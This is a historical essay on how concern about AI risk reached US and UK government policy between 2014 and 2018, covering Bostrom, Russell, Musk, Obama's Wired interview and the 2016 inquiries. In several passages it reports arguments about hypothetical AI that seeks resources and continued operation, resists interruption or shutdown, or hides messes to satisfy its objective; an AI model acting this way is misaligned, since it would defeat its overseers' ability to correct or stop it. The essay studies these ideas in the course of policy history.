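# How AI risk first reached government policymakers, 2014–2018

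## The channels into government and three explanations for them

AI risk is the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, especially by acting outside human control. For most of the history of computing, novelists paid it more attention than officials did, but that changed between 2014 and 2018. In 2016, the White House asked the public about the safety and control of AI, and it published reports on AI that autumn. President Barack Obama discussed superintelligent machines in an interview with *Wired* magazine. Committees in both houses of the UK Parliament held inquiries into AI, and researchers at the University of Oxford began to study how governments might handle it.

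Several things could explain why policymakers listened to a worry about machines that did not exist. Famous people had voiced it, professors had written about it in academic form, and a small community had spent years training people to argue it. Or officials might have asked about AI anyway.

### The claim and the machines it was about

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, stated the claim most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have no reason to stop at a reasonable number, or to spare anything it could turn into paperclips. The example depends on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, as the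 philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions explained in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014).

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks Bostrom's argument into premises. A superintelligence would be able to bring the earth's resources, including people, under its control. Its intelligence would not determine its goals. Whatever its goals, it would probably seek more resources and continued operation, because these help with nearly any goal (Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence). Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. The argument does not require the AI to be malicious or conscious. One can object that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at ethics, and would see that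 making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. The objection fails if "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals, and much of the philosophical dispute is over whether it can mean only that.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, reached a similar worry from engineering. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he pointed out that when a system maximizes an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it sets, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The system will always sacrifice something the objective leaves out to get a slightly better score, so the user gets "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a car told only to minimize journey time would not account for passengers' comfort or pedestrians' safety.

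This kind of failure does not require a superintelligence. Alex Kozak of X, Google's experimental research lab, gave the White House the example of a cleaning robot that covers up messes because that is easier than removing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, reprinted his comment in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. A person can correct the robot, but the fear is that nobody could correct a more capable system.

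The distinction between narrow and general AI, which officials in both countries adopted, was therefore important. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. General AI, or AGI, is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, described a "broad chasm" between the two and agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote put expert estimates at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) made the same distinction, noting that AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol,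 could only play Go.

AI risk in the strong sense is a claim about general AI. US officials used the phrase "safety and control", which covers much more, including how a driverless car behaves on a road unlike any in its training data. An official who asked about safety and control in 2016 was not necessarily asking about AI risk, so it would be easy to overcount the cases in which concern about AI risk reached government.

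### The AI risk community

The AI risk community is the network of groups, research institutes and funders that treated AI risk as a priority before most AI researchers did. It grew out of two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and some of them decided that preventing human extinction was among the top priorities. The network included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford and which closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute in the United States and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge worked closely with them. The network's boundary is unclear because some of these institutes were part of universities and employed people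 with ordinary academic careers. A community-trained person is someone whose knowledge of AI risk, and whose career in it, came mainly through the network. Russell doesn't fit this definition because he was an eminent computer scientist long before he took up the subject.

### How a claim gets into the official record

A request for information is about the least demanding tool a US agency has. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may respond. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) that agencies generally use such requests when they are still deciding whether to act. It cautioned that a notice in the Federal Register may reach only those who were likely to take part anyway.

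In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI". Non-experts could reply, but replies were limited to 2,000 words and due within 25 days. OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies, and Felten and Lyons (2016) announced their release that September in *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. OSTP had no duty to use any of them. A comment therefore shows that its author wanted to reach the White House and knew how, but not whom the White House wanted to hear from. The workshops OSTP ran at the same time are better evidence of that because the organizers picked the speakers.

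A select committee in the UK Parliament works in a more structured way, and its members are MPs or peers from several parties who hold no government post. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, a committee usually publishes terms of reference, calls for written evidence, questions some respondents in person, and then reports with recommendations. Ministers must reply, usually within 60 days according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but need not agree. Commons committees mostly examine the work of government departments, while the House of Lords can set up a special committee to study one subject for about a year, as it did for AI.

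The 2016 Commons inquiry left good records for tracing influence. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its hearing transcripts number every question, so a reader can see whether an MP or a witness raised a subject, and the final report's footnotes show whose evidence the MPs relied on. The government took 96 days to reply.

### Main events, 2014–2018

The dates for the Commons inquiry come from UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and those for the White House workshops come from Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016).

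- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **14 November 2014:** Russell publishes his warning about misstated objectives on the website Edge.org.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- **22 March 2016:** The Commons Science and Technology Committee opens its inquiry into robotics and AI.
- **3 May 2016:** The White House announces four AI workshops and an interagency subcommittee.
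- **24 May 2016:** The first workshop meets in Seattle; in London the Commons committee hears its first witnesses.
- **27 June 2016:** OSTP publishes its request for information.
- **28 June 2016:** A workshop in Pittsburgh takes up safety and control; the Commons committee holds its second hearing.
- **6 September 2016:** OSTP releases the 161 responses.
- **12 October 2016:** The White House and the Commons committee both publish their reports.
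- **October 2016:** *Wired* publishes its interview with Obama.
- **30 November 2016:** A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence".
- **16 January 2017:** The UK government's reply to the Commons committee appears.
- **October 2017:** A House of Lords committee on AI is publishing written evidence.
- **April 2018:** The Lords committee reports.
- **September 2018:** US officials ask the public whether to revise the government's 2016 plan for AI research.

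### Three explanations and a rival

The first possible explanation is fame. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned publicly about AI, newspapers repeated their warnings, and politicians then needed something to say about it. When the White House announced its workshops, a LessWrong user wondered what had changed. A reply under *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* pointed to Bostrom's bestseller, a popular blog series, Musk and an open letter.

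Another explanation is that academic standing made the warnings credible. Governments routinely consult professors on unfamiliar technical subjects, and a warning that sounds like science fiction becomes respectable when it comes from Oxford or Berkeley with citations. On this view, Musk drew attention to AI risk, but officials waited for professors to tell them whether to take it seriously.

The third explanation is that community-trained people deserve the credit. They had worked on the problem for years when few others had, so they could supply arguments, drafts and staff once anyone in government took an interest. On this account, the celebrities and some of the professors had learned to worry about AI from them.

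All three may claim too much, because officials had reasons of their own. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that it took up the subject after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Its web page, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, presented the background as industrial strategy, because robotics was one of the "Eight Great Technologies" that ministers had promised to support. In Washington, Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced the workshops with talk of jobs, regulation and systems that "behave in surprising ways", which he could have written without having read Bostrom. Journalists who covered the announcement did connect it to the larger fear, and FedScoop's *White House holding workshops to examine future of A.I* set it beside recent public talk of an apocalyptic threat. London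 did not copy Washington, since the MPs started six weeks earlier. AlphaGo's victory the week before they started may have drawn attention to AI, but the committee did not give it as a reason.

### Four questions to put to the record

The explanations differ about what happened at particular moments, so it helps to examine each hearing, report or interview separately and find out four things about it.

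1. **Who prompted the question?** If an MP opened with a celebrity's warning, fame had some effect, whatever the witnesses went on to tell the committee. If the subject came up through a routine review of policy, officials deserve the credit.
2. **Who was invited to answer?** This covers witnesses and workshop speakers, and leaves out people who merely sent something in.
3. **Whose evidence did officials quote?** A footnote to a submission shows that somebody read it and found it usable. Being quoted in order to be contradicted also counts for something, but for less.
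4. **What did the government adopt?** A recommendation, a budget line or a new body is worth more than a sympathetic paragraph, and each needs a check on whether it dealt with general AI or only with the narrow systems already on sale.

The answers need not agree. For example, a famous person might prompt a question, a professor might answer it for the government from a brief written by a community-trained researcher, and the government might then change nothing. Influence through private meetings will also look smaller than it was, because those meetings leave few records.

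A harder problem is that the three labels overlap, and all three apply to Bostrom. He was an Oxford professor, a bestselling author and a founder of the AI risk community, and he figured in the events of 2016 in each role. As director of FHI, he sent OSTP four technical research topics, including how to keep an AI from resisting interruption, and cited work done with Google DeepMind. Stephen Smith wrote to the same office for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. He treated Bostrom as the author of a popular book whose claims most AI researchers doubted, and grouped him with prominent people "from non-AI disciplines". In London, FHI submitted evidence to the Commons committee jointly with three other groups from the AI risk community, according to the list of written evidence in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's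 *Oral evidence* (2016).

Bostrom was an academic, a well-known author and a member of the community, so assigning him to only one of the three explanations would decide the argument by definition. The better rule is to ask which of these roles visibly mattered at each step. If officials cited his institute's paper on a technical question, that step counts for academic standing. If an interviewer raised his book because readers had heard of it, the step counts for fame. If his evidence reached a committee because colleagues in the network organized a joint submission, the step counts for the community, even if the committee read the submission because of its Oxford letterhead. If nobody recorded why they listened to him, the step counts for none of the three.

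## The case that famous people got AI risk heard

Elon Musk fits this case more clearly than Bostrom does. In 2014 he ran the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had no academic standing in AI. If politicians took his view of AI seriously, it was because he was rich, famous and successful in other technologies. Much the same is true of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Stephen Hawking, a cosmologist who had never worked on AI.

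The strongest version of the case is that these three gave the subject an audience that books and papers could not. Few politicians had reason to read a philosopher on superintelligence, but they followed the news, they met wealthy industrialists, and journalists asked them about what famous people had said. A warning from Musk reached them without anyone arranging a hearing, and they needed an answer to it. The timing also fits, since most of the warnings came in 2014 and 2015 and the official inquiries followed in 2016. In their reports, the White House alluded to "influential industry leaders" and British MPs quoted Musk and Hawking.

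### The public warnings

The sequence starts in early May 2014 with *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about AI then in cinemas. It argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. Four scientists signed it: Hawking, Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. Only Hawking's name appeared in the headline.

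The article had more than Hawking's fame behind it. Russell was the only one of the four who worked in AI. Moss (2014), on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The article said that little serious research on the problem existed outside small non-profit institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced its list of examples, which were the Cambridge centre, FHI itself, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. All four belonged to the AI risk community. The article therefore partly supports each of the three explanations, with fame contributing the headline and the readers it drew.

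Musk gave his best-known warning about AI on Friday, 24 October 2014, at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Answering an audience question, he said that people should be very careful with AI, that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and that he favored some regulatory oversight, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported from the event. He also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and that was the phrase that spread. By Monday the *Washington Post*, *Time* and *Fortune* had all carried it, the last two in Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014).

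Gates commented on AI risk on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. When a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. He expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought this could go well if people managed it. But he thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He added that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) noted that Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research.

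Days before, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said he "fundamentally" did not believe that AI presented any great risks, as The Week's *Bill Gates* reported. Horvitz knew far more about AI than Gates, but Gates got the headlines. Gates repeated his agreement with Musk and Hawking in another Reddit session, which Hutt (2016) covered for the World Economic Forum in March 2016 in *Bill Gates on Reddit*. The White House announced its workshops two months later.

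These warnings were less independent than they looked in the press. Gates cited Musk, and both men were answering questions rather than raising the subject themselves. The Reddit user who questioned Gates already used the terms "machine superintelligence" and "existential threat", so by early 2015 the vocabulary of Bostrom's book was circulating among people who asked famous men about technology. This weakens any claim that the celebrities discovered the problem. It weakens the claim that they got it heard less, because a minister or a president would mostly have noticed the names.

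### Musk's meeting with Obama

The case for fame would be much stronger if Musk had persuaded the president in private, and Musk has said that he tried. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had been "warning everyone I could" about AI, that he had met Obama "just for one reason", and that Obama had listened (quoted in Sportskeeda, *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors about "AI danger"*). He repeated the story on Twitter in April 2023, adding that he had used his only private meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation instead of promoting Tesla or SpaceX (Fortune, 2023).

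Other records confirm that the two men met several times. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk went to the White House multiple times during the Obama years. A list from the Obama Presidential Library (2022) gives dates for the photographs that archivists released after a request for every picture of Musk. CBS News covered a dinner that Musk and Obama attended in San Francisco in February 2015, after Obama spent the day at a cybersecurity summit at Stanford. This dinner cannot have been the private meeting if Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff* is correct that about a dozen technology executives were at the table, although *Fortune* mentioned it beside Musk's claim in 2023.

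| Date | Occasion | Could this be the meeting Musk describes? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2010 | Tour of a rocket facility at Cape Canaveral | Unlikely, more than four years before his MIT remark |
| 7 April 2014 | Visit to the White House | Possible, though he had not yet made his best-known warnings |
| February 2015 | Dinner at a San Francisco restaurant | No, about a dozen technology figures attended |
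| 23 March 2015 | Private White House dinner with scientific leaders | No, it was a group dinner |
| 21 May 2015 | Visit to the White House | The best fit by date |

The May 2015 visit fits this case because it came after Musk's warnings and his gift for safety research, but the connection is still a guess. The entry for that day does not list a subject or any other attendees. The library also describes its release as selective, so other meetings may be missing from it.

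Obama's own words partly support Musk's story. In the *Wired* interview he mentioned having spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligent machines, so AI probably came up between them at some point. But Musk is the only source for the claims that he met Obama alone, devoted the meeting to AI and asked for regulation. As far as these accounts go, he first told the story to Rogan, after Obama had left office, when it suited him to have warned about AI early. Even by his own account, his fame got him little more than a hearing. He said he had warned Obama, Congress and the governors, and complained that hardly anyone had grasped the danger.

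### Musk's speech to the governors

The better-documented case occurred on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. This was nine months after the White House report on AI, so it cannot explain anything that happened in 2016, but it clearly shows how fame got the subject in front of politicians.

The governors had come to hear about technology in general. Musk answered questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, and spoke about solar power, space travel and self-driving cars. Before he reached AI, he also asked the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). Then Sandoval asked, grinning, whether robots would take everyone's jobs. According to *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017),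 from the public radio station WNCW, Musk agreed that robots would do everything better than people, but he was worried about more than the job market and called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

Sandoval had asked about employment, but Musk chose to talk about extinction. A less famous guest might have kept to the governor's question, and would probably not have been on the stage. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*, noticed that Musk seemed unusually subdued and that he cited his access to the most advanced AI as a reason for the governors to believe him. This claim to inside knowledge had some basis, since he had helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015.

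Musk proposed that governments regulate AI before anything went wrong, arguing that it would be too late by the time they reacted to a disaster (SiliconANGLE, 2017). The argument depends on his premise about extinction. Regulators usually learn from accidents, and for most technologies this works tolerably well because people survive the accidents. He did not tell the governors what a rule about a technology that did not yet exist should require. Three weeks later he made a milder proposal, that governments should study AI, which the White House had done the previous year. By then Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had criticized his warnings, according to *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017).

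### The *Wired* interview

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired*. In August, Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, interviewed him and Joi Ito about AI for more than an hour in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. The magazine put the conversation online on 12 October, the day the White House published its report.

Ito directed the MIT Media Lab, where engineers work alongside designers and social scientists. He was invited to the interview because Obama had enjoyed his company. In Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, he said that they first met on 8 October 2015, over a long lunch with four of the president's technology staff, including Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, and her deputy, Alexander Macgillivray. They discussed AI, among many other things. Sam Kass, a former White House nutrition adviser who held a Media Lab fellowship, was one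 of the people who had told Obama to meet Ito. When the White House and *Wired* were deciding whom to invite, Obama asked for Ito. MIT News also reported that the president selected him.

None of the three explanations predicts this. Ito was well known in technology circles and ran a university laboratory, but Boing Boing (2016) introduced him as an investor and former head of Creative Commons, which promotes open copyright licenses. He did not come from the AI risk community, and he reached the president through a nutrition adviser's recommendation. Ito is the source for the account of the lunch, as Musk is for the account of his own meeting, but Ito gave a date and named four witnesses, so someone could check what he said.

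Obama began the discussion with general AI, before anyone had mentioned Musk. He described it as something from films in which computers decide that people are not useful and either drug them or put them in the Matrix. His impression, "based on talking to my top science advisers", was that this remained a reasonably long way off. He thought it worth considering because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialized AI, his term for narrow AI. Crosbie quotes this exchange in *Obama Reassures USA*, and the headline captures how it came across. Obama attributed his estimate of when general AI might arrive to his science advisers, not to any celebrity.

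Obama had more to say about the systems already in use. He said they could make the economy much more productive, but could also eliminate jobs, suppress wages and increase inequality. Somebody would also have to decide whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid a pedestrian if that meant hitting a wall and killing the passenger. "It's a moral decision," he said, and asked who would be setting the rules, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*.

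Dadich then said that people like Musk and Bostrom were concerned that AI might outpace our ability to understand it, and he asked how to protect humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute published this part of the interview on its website. Obama said he would start with the more immediate concern. For example, he said, the successor to a program that could play Go might be able to maximize profits on the New York Stock Exchange, and whoever got there first could bring the market down. Or somebody could tell an algorithm to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch some missiles. If that was its only job, and it was self-teaching and very effective, "then you've got problems".

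The second example is surprisingly close to Bostrom's paperclips. But Obama had been asked about losing control of AI, and he described people misusing it. In his example an enemy chooses a bad goal on purpose, so the remedy, as he said, is better cybersecurity. Bostrom and Russell were worried about a well-meaning designer who writes down a goal slightly wrong, which better defenses against hackers would not prevent.

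Obama summed up by saying that his instruction to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry instead about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems. In the magazine's text, he introduces this with "I think my directive", while in the video, as transcribed in Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016), he calls it part of his directive. Neither version establishes that he gave a formal order. They do suggest that he had considered the subject in a security setting and ranked it below hacking, though the "yet" left room to change the ranking later.

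Ito generally agreed but noted that a few people thought there was a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He believed it would take a dozen or two separate breakthroughs, so one could monitor progress by watching for them. Obama joked that you just needed "somebody close to the power cord", ready to yank it out of the wall when you saw it about to happen. That would work only if people recognized the moment and the machine did not stop them. A few weeks earlier, FHI had told the White House that a machine might do so, when it proposed research on how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption. Obama may never have seen that submission.

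Elsewhere in the interview he took the subject more seriously. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, he said "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about the superintelligent machine, and he saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would indicate general intelligence on the horizon. He said that if it arrived in three decades or five, if ever, future generations would be able to see it coming and figure it out. He named Musk but not Bostrom, although Dadich had named both.

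Musk seems to have had less influence on the content of the idea. By his own account, he had asked Obama for regulation, but Obama proposed watching for signs of general AI. That was close to Ito's advice about breakthroughs and to what officials were already doing, since they had asked researchers at that summer's workshops how the government could recognize milestones on the way to general AI. Some of the people most worried about AI risk didn't want Musk's remedy either. In 2016, Nate Soares, MIRI's director, advised the White House against broad regulatory interventions and in favor of technical research. So Obama adopted a weak form of Musk's worry, and his response resembled what his staff and the specialists were suggesting.

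Dadich then asked whether AI might bring a new arms race. Obama said that international norms and ways of verifying them were in their infancy, for cybersecurity generally and AI in particular, and that offense and defense were hard to tell apart. He wanted the United States to offer to restrain itself if others did the same, but he doubted that Russia, China and Iran shared its values and norms. Ito was more hopeful, because researchers around the world still wanted to talk to each other and public money could encourage them to share their work. Obama came closest to an international policy on AI in this exchange, and his worry was about rival states.

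Obama then brought the conversation back to jobs, which he felt they had neglected. He said most people spent little time worrying about the singularity, the point at which machines race ahead of human intelligence, and wanted to know whether a machine would replace them at work. He was fairly optimistic because earlier technologies had created new jobs, but he thought this time might be different because AI applied so widely. Skilled people would do well and low-wage workers might become redundant, he said in an excerpt in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*. He also discussed redesigning the social compact and alluded to paying everyone a basic income. Jezebel's headline, *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* (2016), roughly matched his priorities.

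Ito, whom Obama had chosen for the conversation, also treated AI mainly as a present social problem and was much less interested in superintelligence or what AI might do by itself decades later. He was bothered by AI researchers who hoped that a general AI would spare them the mess of politics. "We can't think that machines will just figure it all out for us," he told MIT News, and he wanted social scientists, lawyers and philosophers involved as well as computer scientists. He also observed that most of the billion-dollar laboratories now belonged to businesses, whereas in the past the government would have helped a group of academics.

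Obama's interview with Dadich therefore supports a limited version of the case. Famous names prompted the question, and Obama mentioned one of them when he explained why some precaution was sensible. But he took his view of the timing from his scientific advisers, and he ranked general AI below cyberattacks and unemployment as a concern. Dadich might have asked about superintelligence without Musk, since Obama had already brought up the Matrix. That seems less likely to have led to a serious remark about benchmarks, because Obama treated the films as an exercise for the imagination but linked Musk's concern to prudence.

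### Did the names do harm?

Several people thought that famous people had made it harder for officials to think clearly about AI. Sven Koenig, writing to the White House on behalf of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, complained that the media featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts" and had left parts of the public afraid of superhuman machines. He said most experts thought such machines were decades away and might never arrive. He worried that people who overestimated AI would use it where it didn't work, and might turn against the research when it disappointed them. Stephen Smith, in the submission that grouped Bostrom with prominent outsiders, feared that false perceptions of a threat would lead governments to curtail research.

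Other critics objected more to the warnings than to the people giving them. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", and that officials should not use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the fear of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. Two years later, in *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford (2018) was still critical of the publicity. He pointed out that none of the prominent public figures issuing warnings was an AI expert, and he singled out Musk's rhetoric as especially extreme.

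Soares's own submission contains a direct answer to Day's point. The worry is about misstated goals and does not depend on machines becoming conscious. The charge of science fiction does not address this worry either. Ford's complaint is accurate about Musk, Hawking and Gates, but Russell, who was an expert, also signed Hawking's article.

Koenig's objection is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what the public took from the warnings. "Summoning the demon" is a bad description of a system that follows a badly written objective. The phrase suggests malice and made it easier for skeptics to answer a claim about demons instead of the actual argument. Still, the office that received Koenig's complaint had asked about safety and control after two years of such warnings, so the publicity had at least not stopped officials from raising the subject. Smith expressed doubts about superintelligence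 but called in the same letter for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The celebrities may have made the argument less precise, but the submissions give no sign that they kept it from being heard.

Famous people also disagreed about the danger. Musk and Gates had warned of superintelligence, but Zuckerberg, who was just as famous, thought the warnings were wrong, and Horvitz could speak for Microsoft, which Gates had co-founded. Politicians therefore couldn't settle the matter by fame and had to ask experts. Obama said he had asked his science advisers.

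### Who briefed the president?

The president's daily diary logs his meetings and calls, so it should show whether Obama and Musk were ever alone together, when, and for how long. Visitor logs would help with the White House visits, but they would miss anything that happened in California, and they list names and times without the subject discussed. The first volume of Obama's memoirs doesn't help because it ends in 2011. Anyone can request papers from the Obama library under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the list of Musk photographs came out.

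The most useful papers would be the notes Obama's staff prepared for him before the August interview. Presidents rarely give hour-long interviews without notes on the likely questions, and a question about Musk was very likely. The notes would show who drafted the line about a reasonably long way off, and whether the idea of benchmarks came from the OSTP workshops, Ito or elsewhere. Smith and Macgillivray were at the lunch with Ito in 2015, and Felten announced the AI workshops the following spring, so they should know whether the president had asked for that work, and whether he did so after talking to Musk. A note from Obama to his science office in the summer of 2015 asking what to make of Musk's warnings, if one exists, would be far better evidence that fame mattered than anything he told *Wired*.

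## The case that academic standing got AI risk heard

Obama said his estimate of when general AI might arrive came from his science advisers. Governments employ such advisers because politicians cannot check technical claims themselves, and the advisers consult universities. In the Government Office for Science's *Annual Report 2014-15*, Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, described his office as a "transmission mechanism" between expert communities and policymakers.

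Officials have reason to prefer a professor's warning to a celebrity's, because they may have to defend any warning they pass on to a minister or a journalist. It is easier to say that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge advise caution than that the head of a car company is worried. By 2016, officials could get an academic opinion on AI risk from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London or Berkeley.

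### University addresses

Oxford already had FHI. In 2012 the philosophy professor Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, so at first it had little more than its founders' names. Around the time of the centre's first public lecture, Rees said that the main threats to human survival "now come from people, not from nature", according to the South China Morning Post.

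Rees was a cosmologist like Hawking and knew no more about AI than him. His reputation drew attention to AI risk much as fame would, but he also used it to start an institution that could hire people to study the subject.

In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, an old British charity that funds research in many disciplines, gave £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER and a Cambridge humanities center had proposed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that it would run for ten years under Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. Bostrom would lead a partner group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial and Stuart Russell one at Berkeley. The University of Cambridge (2015) introduced the project to the public by raising the possibility that machines "might become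 much more intelligent than humans".

The Leverhulme grant is the best evidence that AI risk had become an ordinary academic subject, because the Trust was not part of the AI risk community. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) mentions another new center with less independent backing, the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, ran across Oxford and Cambridge. Its money came from the Future of Life Institute's grants program, which Musk's $10 million gift had helped to finance, so some of the academic standing was paid for by a celebrity.

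### A survey of experts

Bostrom's argument has several premises, so an official cannot easily put it in a briefing. In 2012 and 2013 he and Vincent Müller, a philosopher also at Oxford, produced something much easier to quote by asking AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted that some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or thought it science fiction. They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed.

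The survey covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is close to general AI and well short of superintelligence. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They also divided probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

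Müller and Bostrom sent the questions to four groups. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, gives the median years for each group in its *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. The row below for the most-cited researchers comes from a 2014 chapter by Oxford researchers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
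| People at conferences on general AI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited researchers, exactly the same as its combined row, which may be a copying error.

Overall, 31% of the people approached replied, but the rate was only 10% for the Greek association and 65% for attendees of the conferences on general AI. The conference attendees presumably take general AI seriously, and they gave the earliest dates for both the 50% and the 90% chance. The 50% date for all respondents combined is the same as theirs.

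Müller and Bostrom may have made the problem worse by telling researchers in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which gave anyone who thought the subject was silly a good reason to delete the email. Anticipating this, they urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", and warned that the survey would show what researchers believed only if nearly everybody answered.

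The survey was still useful to officials because it let them cite the expectations of AI researchers instead of a philosopher's argument. They could write that leading researchers gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050 without deciding whether the orthogonality thesis was true. Such dates soon appeared in official texts, including the footnote in the White House's 2016 report. But quoting the date alone left out Bostrom's worry about control, since a researcher could expect such machines by 2050 and expect no trouble from them.

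By 2026 such surveys were much larger, but most of the researchers invited still did not answer them. AI Impacts' 2023 survey received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

### The chief scientific adviser's report

Beckstead and Ord included the survey in their chapter of Walport's first themed annual report, *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. The British government published the report in November 2014, two years before the full survey paper appeared in a book. When Walport announced the theme in the Government Office for Science's *Annual Report 2013-14*, he was concerned that Britain might become "overly cautious" and miss out on valuable inventions. He had not set out to investigate AI or extinction.

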